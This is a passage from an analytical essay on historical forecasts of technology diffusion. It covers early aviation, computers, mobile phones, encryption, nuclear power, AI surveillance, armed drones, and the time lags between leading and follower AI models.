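|---|---|---|
| A hop of 60 metres | Santos-Dumont, October 1906 | 5 years too late |
| A closed circuit of one kilometre | Henri Farman, January 1908 | nearly 4 years too late |
| A flight as long as the Wrights' best of 1905 | Farman, October 1908 | 3 years too late |
| A crossing of the English Channel | Louis Blériot, July 1909 | over 2 years too late |

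These errors are minimums, because Wilbur said only that nobody would succeed within five years. He was wrong under every definition of success, but by much less under the stricter ones.

A cruder method would have served him better. The Lilienthal Museum's *Navigating the Air*, a contemporary survey of the rival experimenters, judged that Santos-Dumont, after his November flight, was hardly as far advanced as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903, a lag of about three years. Adding three years to the date of the Wrights' 24-mile flight, October 1905, gives October 1908, when Farman flew about as far. The match is partly luck, since the estimate relies on a single earlier lag, and the French had watched Wilbur fly by October 1908.

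Wilbur gave his reasons in a letter to Chanute of 27 January 1908. The European machines relied on dihedral, wings set in a shallow V so that the aircraft tends to right itself, and he thought no such machine would ever be practical. The pilot of a Wright machine kept it balanced by twisting the wings and moving the rudder, and Wilbur expected the brothers' patents to protect that system. He had seen no sign of a third way to balance an aircraft.

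This argument was better than its result suggests. According to *Wake Up Call*, another timeline, other builders could read the Wrights' patents but did not understand how to control an aircraft in all three axes until the brothers demonstrated it publicly in 1908. A French journal had printed the details in January 1906, but the members of the Aéro-Club de France ignored them or missed their importance.

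But Wilbur assumed that rivals had to solve his problem before they could achieve anything that mattered, which was the same mirror-imaging as in Groves's forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Farman bought an aeroplane from the Voisin brothers' factory in September 1907, added dihedral to its wings and flew his one-kilometre circuit less than four months later. The Europeans also had stronger engines. Santos-Dumont had 50 horsepower for his prize-winning flights, compared with 16 in the Wrights' 1904 machine, and the extra power may have made up for his clumsy design.

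Other people had expected rivals to catch up much sooner than they did. Wilbur wrote to Chanute on 16 January 1908, three days after Farman's circuit, that when the brothers first announced their success, people had believed others would soon equal it, on the principle that "what one can do, others can do". So in 1906 the developer's forecast was too slow and the popular one too fast, and an anecdote about either alone would give a misleading idea of what people thought at the time.

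### Copying and buying aeroplanes

Wilbur's five-year forecast applied to rivals working alone, and the brothers were much less confident that nobody would copy them. They thought flight was very hard to invent but possibly easy to steal, as Invention & Technology puts it, and they refused to show the machine to anyone who had not signed a contract. In another letter to Chanute, Wilbur worried that a buyer who saw enough to be convinced might also conclude that the machine would be easy to duplicate.

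The early copies suggest that he worried too much about descriptions. According to *The Prize Patrol*, part of an online biography of the brothers, Captain Ferdinand Ferber of the French army built a crude version of their 1901 glider from what Chanute had told him. In 1904 Ernest Archdeacon, a rich patron of French aviation, had the 1902 glider copied. The copy's flights reached 65 feet, about a tenth of what the Wrights had managed, and the French discarded the control system because they did not see the need for it. Robert Esnault-Pelterie, however, said he had followed Chanute's description exactly and reported the same performance as the Wrights, according to a biography on the site Dayton History Books.

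Archdeacon and the Wrights drew opposite conclusions. In a speech of November 1907, reprinted with Chanute's letter to Wilbur Wright of 4 January 1908, he said that nothing could stop engineers from copying the best machines in every detail, so a government that paid the Wrights a million francs would be wasting its money. He was wrong to doubt that the brothers had flown, but closer to the truth about what would happen once other engineers saw them fly.

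The Wrights first planned to sell to governments, and Wilbur expected too much too soon. When Ferber claimed success with his own aircraft in 1905, Wilbur congratulated him. He told Chanute in a letter of 8 November that this helped the brothers, because other European governments would now have to come to them at once. Wilbur rejected selling the invention to one government as a secret. He wrote to Chanute on 27 December 1905 that he could not know how the buyer would use it and disliked hiding it until it was "stale and useless".

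Governments were slow to buy the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* describes the negotiations. In December 1905, while France was quarrelling with Germany over Morocco, a French syndicate signed a contract to buy one aeroplane for $200,000 and give it to the army. By the spring the crisis had passed. The French asked for more time and better performance, and the deal collapsed. In 1906 the brothers offered Britain one machine and training for $100,000, and offered the knowledge needed to build more for another $100,000. The British thought this exorbitant and put the money into their own programme.

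The French and British governments both seem to have overrated their own engineers. Ferber had told the Wrights that the French government would pay less because of his own progress, but his motorised glider could not sustain flight. Britain's army aeroplane first flew in October 1908, more than two years after the British turned the Wrights down. A government that expects to have its own version soon has little reason to buy, so an optimistic forecast of domestic success can delay a technology's spread.

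By the end of 1907 the price had fallen to $25,000, which Wilbur quoted to the American army for a two-person aeroplane. Governments began buying from several makers, many of them French, so poorer states did not need to invent anything themselves. By the summer of 1914 at least twenty states had military aeroplanes, including all the great powers but also Bulgaria, Serbia, Romania, Greece, Argentina, Chile and Siam.

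Wilbur rightly expected large government demand in the long run, but he greatly underestimated it. In January 1908 he told Chanute that the governments would each spend "many times $200,000" on flying machines within fifteen years. In July 1917 the American Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in a single act, which was 3,200 times $200,000.

Chanute was worse at foreseeing uses. In an article of March 1904, reproduced on the science history site todayinsci, he expected aeroplanes to serve for sport but not as commercial carriers. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of an aeroplane would increase its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so large machines would be too heavy for their wings. He noted that this held for the same design. Later designers changed the design, with stronger engines and higher speeds, and by 1919 passengers could fly daily between London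 and Paris.

### How many computers a country needs

Early estimates for computers concerned how many would be needed. Sir Charles Darwin, director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote in a memorandum of April 1946 that it was very possible that one machine would solve all the problems the country would ask of it. The historian Jack Copeland has published the memorandum.

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and Britain's leading expert on calculating machines, gave a slightly higher figure. Vivian Bowden, whom the firm Ferranti had hired to sell computers, asked his advice in about 1951. In "The Language of Computers" (*American Scientist*, 1970), Bowden recalled that Hartree thought three machines, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do every calculation Britain would ever need, and that nobody else would be able to afford one. Bowden was recalling the conversation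 some twenty years later, as a joke about how wrong everyone had been, so his exact words deserve little trust, but Darwin's memorandum makes the gist believable.

In the United States, Howard Aiken of Harvard, who had designed one of the first large automatic calculators, held a similar view. The historian I. Bernard Cohen collected the evidence in "Howard Aiken on the Number of Computers Needed for the Nation" (1998). An official remembered Aiken arguing in the late 1940s that there would never be enough work for more than one or two machines of the kind the government was thinking of ordering. In 1952 Aiken said that people had originally thought half a dozen large computers, hidden away in laboratories, would meet the country's needs.

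Estimates like these came from a sensible calculation. These men had spent their careers on mathematical tables and differential equations. They knew roughly how much of that work their countries did, and that an electronic machine could do it thousands of times faster than a person with a desk calculator. Dividing the work by the machine's speed gave a very small number of machines. The estimates were wrong because the amount of work grew. In 1951 the catering firm J. Lyons, which had helped to pay for the Cambridge computer, began using its own version to cost the output of its bakeries, and later to work out wages. In 1956 Aiken still said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever met if one design suited both differential equations and department store bills.

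Cheaper machines followed quickly. IBM's first large scientific computer, the 701, rented for at least $12,000 a month, and the firm built 19. IBM announced the smaller 650 in 1953, rented it for under $4,000 a month, and made nearly 2,000.

The best-known estimate, that there was a world market for about five computers, is attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943, but nobody has found a speech, letter or article from the time in which he said it. IBM's historians suggest that it grew out of a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., at the shareholders' meeting in April 1953. He said that IBM's salesmen had visited 20 possible customers for the 701 expecting five orders and had come back with 18. If so, a sales forecast for one expensive model on one trip has been misquoted as a forecast of the world market for computers. Writers who cite the Watson line as evidence of how badly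 experts forecast should cite Darwin's estimate instead.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile telephones

A similar problem affects the most quoted forecast about mobile telephones. The usual version is that in about 1980 the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, that the United States would have 900,000 mobile subscribers in 2000. Most retellings lead back to "Cutting the Cord", an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. The article dates the study to the early 1980s and gives 900,000 as the forecast for mobile telephones in use worldwide. It doesn't quote the study or name anyone who had read it.

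The size of the error depends on whether the forecast covered the United States or the world. The American industry association counted about 109 million subscribers in the United States at the end of 2000, roughly 120 times the forecast. The International Telecommunication Union counted about 740 million worldwide, roughly 820 times the forecast. Either error would be very large, but without the study we cannot tell which area McKinsey meant, or whether 900,000 was its central estimate or the low end of a range.

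According to *The Economist*, the consultants reasoned that the handsets were absurdly heavy, the batteries kept running out, coverage was patchy and calls cost too much. All of this was true. Motorola's first portable telephone went on sale in 1983 at $3,995, weighed about two pounds and allowed half an hour of conversation. At that price the customers were people who would lose a lot of money by missing a call, and 900,000 may have been a fair guess of their number. By 2000 handsets fitted in a pocket, teenagers were sending text messages, and customers without a bank account could pay in advance. In Uganda, where few people had ever had a fixed line, mobile subscribers outnumbered fixed-line subscribers by 1999.

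### Counting foreign encryption products

Encryption is the closest of these cases to AI, because it can spread as software. Until 2000, American law restricted the export of strong encryption, which protects messages by scrambling them with a secret number called a key. For much of the 1990s, firms could freely export mass-market products only if the keys were at most 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying possible values. The controls could keep strong encryption from foreigners only if foreigners would need a long time to make their own, but officials rarely said how long they expected that to take.

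Opponents of the controls tested this by counting products. In October 1993 Stephen Walker, president of the security firm Trusted Information Systems, told Congress that his staff had found 264 foreign encryption products from 21 countries. Of these, 123 used DES, a standard with 56-bit keys that the American government had published in 1977. The last survey in the series, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), found 805 products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

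The people who ran these surveys wanted the controls removed. Walker's firm sold encryption, and some of the people who wrote the 1999 survey worked for the company that had since bought his firm. The surveys counted products on offer, which shows that foreigners could make encryption but not how many people used it or whether it was sound. Some of the growth in the count between 1993 and 1999 may also come from more thorough searching. Even so, a buyer outside the United States needed only one sound product, and it is hard to believe that none of the 805 was sound.

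In *Applied Cryptography* (1996), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier offers an explanation for how DES escaped government control. He writes that the National Security Agency, which advised on the design, thought DES would exist only as hardware, and would never have agreed to the standard had it known that the published details would let people implement it in software. A government can stop special chips at the border, but a program costs almost nothing to copy. The explanation fits the facts well, but Schneier gives it as an off-the-record remark, so, like the Watson line, it is unconfirmed until somebody finds a document that supports it.

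### The first version and its first use

In the best-documented of these forecasts, the forecaster estimated how many people would want the first version of a machine at its current price and for its current use. Hartree and Aiken did this for computers, and McKinsey apparently did it for telephones. Chanute did it for aeroplanes when he scaled up the existing design. Each estimate was reasonable for the first version, but cheaper versions attracted new buyers, who found new uses, and those uses gave manufacturers a reason to make the next version even cheaper.

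Developers may be especially prone to this error because they know the first version so well. In 1951 Hartree knew better than anyone in Britain what computers were used for, but the uses he knew did not include running a bakery. The error also affects forecasts of the S-curve's ceiling more than forecasts of its timing. Hartree thought three computers would always be enough, so adjusting his dates would not have corrected his forecast.

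The explanation does not cover Wilbur Wright's five-year forecast, which came from his belief that only one solution would work and had nothing to do with price or use. People retell the computer and telephone forecasts because the products succeeded, so selection bias is also likely.

### Nuclear power in 2000

Forecasters who expect cheaper versions and wider use can overestimate a technology's spread, as they did with civil nuclear power. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2009*, by Schneider and colleagues, records that in 1973 and 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was about 350, so the forecasts were 10 to 14 times too high.

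Part of the error came from overestimating electricity demand. Demand in the United States had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that would have multiplied it nearly sixfold between 1974 and 2000. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth was closer to 3% a year, which would only double demand over the same period. Utilities did not need the reactors they had ordered to meet the faster growth, and those in the United States later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so fear of accidents cannot be the main reason for the American collapse, though that accident and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 stopped programmes elsewhere.

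The rest of the error came from expecting reactors to get cheaper as manufacturers built more and larger ones. Bupp and Derian found in *Light Water* (1978) that the industry had repeatedly treated the costs it hoped for as costs it had achieved, while the real cost of new American plants kept rising. Grubler found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) that even in France, where a single state utility built dozens of similar reactors, the later ones cost more per kilowatt than the earlier ones.

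Reactors could not spread as computers did, because nobody could sell a small, cheap one to a business such as a bakery. Each reactor took many years to build, so builders had few chances to apply the lessons of one to the next. The only large market for reactors was electricity, which customers could already get from coal. Factories make solar panels by the million, by contrast, and their price later fell further than forecasters expected.

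A forecaster who had concluded from Hartree's mistake that the next version is always cheaper would have made the nuclear forecast worse in 1974. The costs of the reactors already built were available at the time and were a better guide.

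## Counts of states: AI surveillance and armed drones

Researchers have counted the states that bought two recent technologies, AI surveillance and armed drones. Governments can get both without being able to make them. These counts are a different kind of evidence from old letters and memoranda, and the drone count can be compared with a published forecast.

### The 2019 surveillance index

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, reported a surprisingly wide spread of the technology. Feldstein examined 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75 of them (43%). He looked for three types of system, and many countries had more than one. Facial recognition was in 64 countries. Smart-city or safe-city platforms, which connect cameras and sensors to a control centre, were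 in 56. Smart policing, which uses data such as past arrests to guide the police, was in 52 according to the paper's summary and 53 according to its body.

Chinese companies supplied 63 of the 75 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32. Liberal democracies were more likely to have the technology than closed autocracies (51% compared with 37%). Military spending was a better guide than type of government, because 40 of the 50 countries that spent most on their armed forces had AI surveillance.

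One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news articles, company documents, academic papers and other public material for each country. Most sources dated from 2017 to 2019, though a few went back to 2012. Feldstein ranked sources by reliability and accepted blogs and similar pages only if several agreed.

Feldstein coded each country yes or no for documented evidence of AI surveillance, so a country with one city's camera network counted as much as China. He chose this rule because he thought there was too little information to score how heavily each government used its systems. He left out at least eight countries, including Hungary and Peru, where the evidence was only circumstantial.

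### Whether experts had underestimated the spread

Feldstein's first key finding was that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had commonly understood. He did not cite any expert who had forecast a number of countries or a date, so we can't calculate an error in either. Any mistake the experts made was about how many countries already had the technology, and someone can be wrong about that and still forecast its growth correctly.

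*Freedom on the Net 2018*, a survey of internet freedom in 65 countries, is the closest thing to a benchmark in the paper. It found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of those countries in the year to May 2018. Feldstein reported that the number had risen to 47 a year later.

That figure seems to be a mistake. In the country table at the end of his paper, 47 of the 65 countries have AI surveillance from any supplier. The table lists no Chinese company for five of them (Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea), which leaves 42 with a Chinese supplier. Counting all 75 rows the same way gives 63 countries with a Chinese supplier, which matches Feldstein's worldwide total, so the table is probably right.

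Even a rise from 18 to 42 would not show how much the technology spread in a year, because Feldstein was looking specifically for such systems and may have found more that already existed. Kenya and France, both among the 65 countries, had projects before the earlier survey's period ended. Huawei says its cameras in Nairobi were working when the Pope visited in 2015, and Marseille began its project with ZTE, another Chinese company, in 2016. Feldstein acknowledged that it was nearly impossible to say in which year a given system was in use, so his index can't separate new adoption from better searching.

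A documented system also may not be in regular use. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the "smart city" in Phuket, which a minister had boasted about, had turned out to be free Wi-Fi and internet for tourists. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, gives further examples of disappointing systems. People he spoke to in the Philippines described the government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater". Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. The Lahore case is weaker evidence of disuse, since the police could have used the cameras every day without reducing crime.

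Public sources can overstate or understate the use of AI surveillance, because some governments and companies advertise their systems and others hide them. Huawei reportedly claimed in 2018 that its smart-city technology was in 90 countries, while Feldstein found its AI surveillance in only 50. Probably more than the 75 countries in the index had some AI surveillance, but fewer than 75 may well have used it regularly. The index makes it plausible that people in 2019 had not noticed how many governments had bought these systems, but it doesn't show that forecasters tend to underestimate how fast technology spreads.

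### The 2022 edition

Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found the technology in 97 of 179 countries, but he had widened the count for this edition to include "big data" systems as well as AI, and had added a category for social media monitoring.

| Type of system | Countries, 2019 edition | Countries, 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
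| Smart city or safe city | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 or 53 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

Some of the 22 additional countries may have qualified only because the definition was widened. The rise of 14 in facial recognition is a better measure of growth because that category's definition changed little, although more searching could explain part of the increase. The description of the 2022 edition also blurs acquisition and use, describing the 97 governments as having acquired the technology in one sentence and as "actively using" it in another.

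Feldstein last updated the index in March 2022, and the map on the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page still covers the 176 countries of the first edition. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports an April 2026 British assessment that roughly 100 countries had bought commercial spyware, but spyware breaks into particular people's devices, so that figure can't be used to extend Feldstein's series.

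### How a government buys a surveillance system

A government can buy AI surveillance as a complete package. According to Huawei, its project in Kenya included 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a national command centre supporting more than 9,000 police officers. Huawei also helps buyers set up and run their systems, so a government can start using one before it has trained many specialists. The *Wall Street Journal* found that Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia had helped officials spy on political opponents.

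The supplier's government may help pay for the purchase. Feldstein says Mauritius got long-term finance from the Chinese government on condition that it hired Chinese firms, and then brought in Huawei. He thinks that Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have obtained the technology without cheap loans. Huawei also encouraged Ugandan officials to visit Algiers to see its video surveillance in use, and Uganda later agreed to buy a similar system for $126 million.

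Competition between exporters makes it hard for any one country to stop these sales. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, bought mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and got facial recognition cameras from Japan's NEC. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, name the United States, Israel, Russia, Japan, South Korea and several European countries as active alongside China. They add that American companies are especially important suppliers of the underlying hardware. Restrictions on that hardware might therefore affect several exporters at once, but a ban on finished American systems would mostly send buyers elsewhere.

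Many governments had also already done some of the slow work of installing cameras and networks. Police forces had used ordinary security cameras for about 25 years before Feldstein's first count, and cities with cameras and fast networks had less left to install. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had AI surveillance, which Feldstein thought was most likely due to technological underdevelopment, including poor internet access. A forecaster who assumed that every country had to build its cameras and networks from nothing would have underestimated how fast the technology would spread.

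### How many states have armed drones

Counts of armed drones are more useful for forecasting because their sources often give delivery dates. Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns for controls on drones, counts medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. These are reusable aircraft flown by remote control, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The group leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their target.

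Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, updated in November 2026, lists 54 states. Most entries give the date when the state first received its drones or put them into service, and the following series uses those dates.

| End of year | States with armed MALE drones |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 |
| 2015 | 10 |
| 2019 | 17 |
| 2020 | 21 |
| 2021 | 26 |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 39 |
| 2024 | 45 |
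| November 2026 | 54 |

The table counts China as having armed drones by 2015, but this is an assumption because China's entry has no starting date. The dates for Germany, Libya, the Netherlands, Somalia and Spain are unclear, so these five appear only in the last row. Part of the growth since 2024 is therefore an artefact of unclear dates, and only four of the newcomers have clear ones.

Other counts from the time are close to this series. The Australian Army Research Centre counts three countries in 2010, and Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) counts at least ten in February 2016. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, count 18 in a study covering 2001 to 2019. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counts 48 in March 2025.

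The series looks like the first half of an S-curve. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2019, about 1.6 states a year acquired armed drones. A forecaster who extended that rate would have expected about 25 states to have them by the end of 2024, 20 fewer than the actual number.

### What a count includes

Counts from the same list vary widely depending on the rule for including a state. Drone Wars UK's list includes Jordan, which has reportedly withdrawn its drones from service, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan, which may have bought theirs for prestige and may not be able to fly them. It also includes Libya, where contractors probably operate the drones, and Somalia, although Turkey says the first drones it sent there belonged to its own forces in the country. Without these six, 48 states remain. Counting only states that have reportedly used the drones to strike a target reduces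 the number to about 20.

Counting more kinds of drone raises the total. Eighteen of the 54 states on the Drone Wars UK list are African, but Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a dataset of drone purchases by 34 African countries. That dataset covers more than 150 models and goes back to 1980. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also covers military drones of every size. But it tracks transfers between countries, so it could omit a state that makes all its own drones.

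The Australian Army Research Centre says that more than 40 countries had armed drones in 2024 and that 118 have them "today". The second figure probably includes smaller or one-way drones that the first excludes. A forecaster who treated the two figures as a trend would conclude that the total had almost tripled in about two years, and would badly overestimate the speed of spread.

### The forecast that drones would stay rare

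In the mid-2010s researchers disagreed about whether many states would be able to use armed drones. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) argued that many could not, because a drone needs a costly supporting system and its users need experience in coordinating a large number of advanced military platforms. They concluded that drone strikes "would still not proliferate". Their article summarised a longer paper, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), in which they called concerns about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". They had first posted that paper online in 2014, according to Anderson (2014) in *Readings*.

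Michael Horowitz, whose theory of military innovation also stresses organisational capacity, expected the opposite. When a little over 15 countries had armed drones, he told The Cipher Brief that widespread proliferation was inevitable. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* likewise called further spread inevitable. Neither forecast included a number of states or a date, so both would have been hard to prove wrong. Gilli and Gilli's forecast would have been easier to prove wrong, although they didn't say how many states would count as proliferation.

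Gilli and Gilli were largely right about the most advanced drones. Only eight of the 54 states on the Drone Wars UK list fly the armed Reaper or its successor, and all eight belong to NATO. The difficulty of operating these aircraft may explain why so few states fly them, but American governments also refused or delayed sales to states that wanted them.

The forecast failed for cheaper MALE drones. By the end of 2015, the United States, Israel, Britain, Pakistan and Iraq had carried out drone strikes. States that have done so since include Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Djibouti, which are poor and have small armed forces. Anyone judging by industrial and organisational capacity would have ruled these countries out.

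Gilli and Gilli seem to have made the same mirror-imaging error as Groves, by taking the American way of using drones as the standard. The United States flew drones over distant countries and combined them with many other advanced systems. A government fighting insurgents within its own borders may need only a few aircraft, a nearby base and a crew trained by the manufacturer.

They were still right that the organisational work is difficult. According to an American military report, crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with only one working Chinese CH-4 by 2019. Niger received six Turkish drones in 2022 before it had finished training its crews or building a base. But a buyer can pay its supplier to do much of this work. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer promised two years of support. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones in combat within months of ordering them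 in 2020, and Turkish contractors may have operated them.

Another sceptical argument has held up better. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that the spread of drones would have little lasting effect on international stability, because even simple countermeasures could defeat the drones of the time. Ukraine's Bayraktars struck many Russian forces in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but sightings of them then became rare, and observers have confirmed the loss of at least eight. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States has lost more than 70 Reapers and older Predators to Iran and the Houthis in Yemen, whose air defences were limited. The number of states with drones is therefore a poor measure of how much military power they have gained.

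Small and one-way drones, by contrast, need hardly any of the supporting systems that Gilli and Gilli had in mind. Goxho (2026) describes mass adoption of cheap drones by armed groups and by states that previously had no access to the technology. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* says that between 2018 and 2023 the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from 6 to 91. Forecasters who expected drones to spread widely were most clearly right about these types, but there is no good count over time of the states that hold them.

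### American restraint and the sellers who replaced it

The United States was slow to sell armed drones. It belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that are supposed to export large armed drones only in exceptional cases. It supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007, but France did not have them until 2019. In 2015 the United States gave Italy approval to arm its Reapers, but Italian budget problems and political opposition helped delay the arming until 2023.

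China, which is not a member of the regime, sold to states that could not get American drones. The United Arab Emirates had armed Chinese drones by 2015, five years before Washington approved a sale of Reapers to it. The next administration paused that sale. Jordan, another American partner, bought Chinese drones in 2016. CNAS (2017) urged the American government to loosen its rules. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the control regime had helped China enter the market.

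*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) analysed data for 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the paper attributes to China's arrival as an exporter.

American restraint probably slowed the spread of armed drones while there were few other sellers. Nobody can say by how much, because we don't know how many states would have bought Reaper drones if the United States had sold them without restrictions. Once China and then Turkey were selling armed drones, American restraint mainly affected whose drones a state bought. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no binding international agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

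Drone Wars UK finds that 24 states have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021, while Chinese exports have declined. Turkey's first-time buyers include Albania, Croatia, Poland and Romania as well as military governments in the Sahel, so the link with non-democracies may well have weakened since 2019. By the end of that year, Turkey had equipped only one other state on the list, Ukraine. A forecaster who studied only the buyers' industries and armies, or only China's sales up to 2019, would have missed Turkey's exports, the main reason for the growth that followed.

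## Measured time lags between leading AI models and those that catch up

The spread of AI models is easier to track than the spread of armed drones. Researchers have to piece together drone deliveries from news reports to count the states that have them, but anyone can give a new AI model the same tests as an old one and compare the scores. Researchers can therefore work out, within weeks of a release, how long a follower took to match the leader's earlier performance.

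### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag between AI models by comparing when they reached the same test score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as the time from the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the follower to the follower's release date. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the parameters private.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, was released on 12 September 2024 and scores 136.0. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, followed on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.9. An open-weight model had passed o1-preview within 130 days of its release.

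The measured lag depends heavily on the score chosen. The first closed model to reach R1's score of 139.9 was OpenAI's o1, which scores 142.8 and was released on 17 December 2024. By yaroslavvb's formula, R1 was therefore only 34 days behind. But R1 did not match o1's score, and the first open-weight model to exceed it seems to have been Alibaba's Qwen3 of July 2025, about seven months after o1. R1 can thus be correctly described as one month behind, four months behind or not yet level.

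The measured lag also depends on the test used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every test suits models from a particular era, so a single set of tests cannot compare models from all years. On a test hard enough for the models of 2026, nearly all the models of 2023 score close to zero, so their ranking is mostly noise.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and R1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own reproduction of the full model on 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. They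 said the computing cost about $50,000.

OpenAI had expected something like this. In its announcement, it acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said that holding it back would give people more time to discuss the risks. We can't score the forecast because OpenAI didn't say when others would catch up, but unlike Groves, it recognised that other organisations could do the work.

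GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was far more expensive to copy. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, traces how nine models of this kind spread. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory and a rich rival to OpenAI, had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Everyone else had to wait 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B, to download a model as good as GPT-3.

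Cottier (2022) found in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* that access to computing power was a major barrier, while free software tools and publicity about GPT-3 sped up the work. Cottier also reports that the developers were all well-funded companies or collaborations that included companies. Copying did not reduce the computing needed. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's OPT-175B took 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. But the price of each operation had fallen, and Meta could learn from published research.

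GPT-4, released in March 2023, also took a long time to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on one set of machine-learning tasks, finds that more than a year passed before Meta's largest Llama 3 model equalled it. A forecast based on that lag would have had an open-weight model matching o1-preview in late 2025 or later. DeepSeek's R1 arrived in January 2025. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes DeepSeek as the first Chinese AI firm to upend stock markets around the world.

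The lag was probably short mainly because DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. It built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024 with a score of 133.1. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 needed only about 6% more computing than V3 but scored almost seven points higher. A new training technique can spread very quickly among firms that already have a strong model to apply it to, while a firm without one has to first build or copy one.

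### How far behind people thought China was

In the year before R1, several well-placed people estimated how far China was behind the frontier. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said on a podcast that China was possibly two years behind. In May Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a commission advising the American government on AI, put the American lead at two to three years. In July Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but he thought the real gap was in originality. In the autumn Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the Beijing start-up 01.AI, put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind.

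None of them named a test. The table pairs a leading American model of the time with a Chinese model that later passed its score on Epoch AI's index. An earlier Chinese model may also have passed that score, which would make the errors larger.

| Statement | American model | Chinese model that passed it | Lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai: 2 years | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5 months | 19 months too long |
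| Schmidt: 2 to 3 years | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5 months | 19 to 31 months too long |
| Quoted by Liang: 1 to 2 years | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 months | 6 to 18 months too long |
| Lee: 6 to 9 months | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | 2 to 5 months too long |

The speakers may instead have meant that Chinese models then matched American models from two years earlier. That would still have overstated the lag, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14 months. On this reading, Lee was about right.

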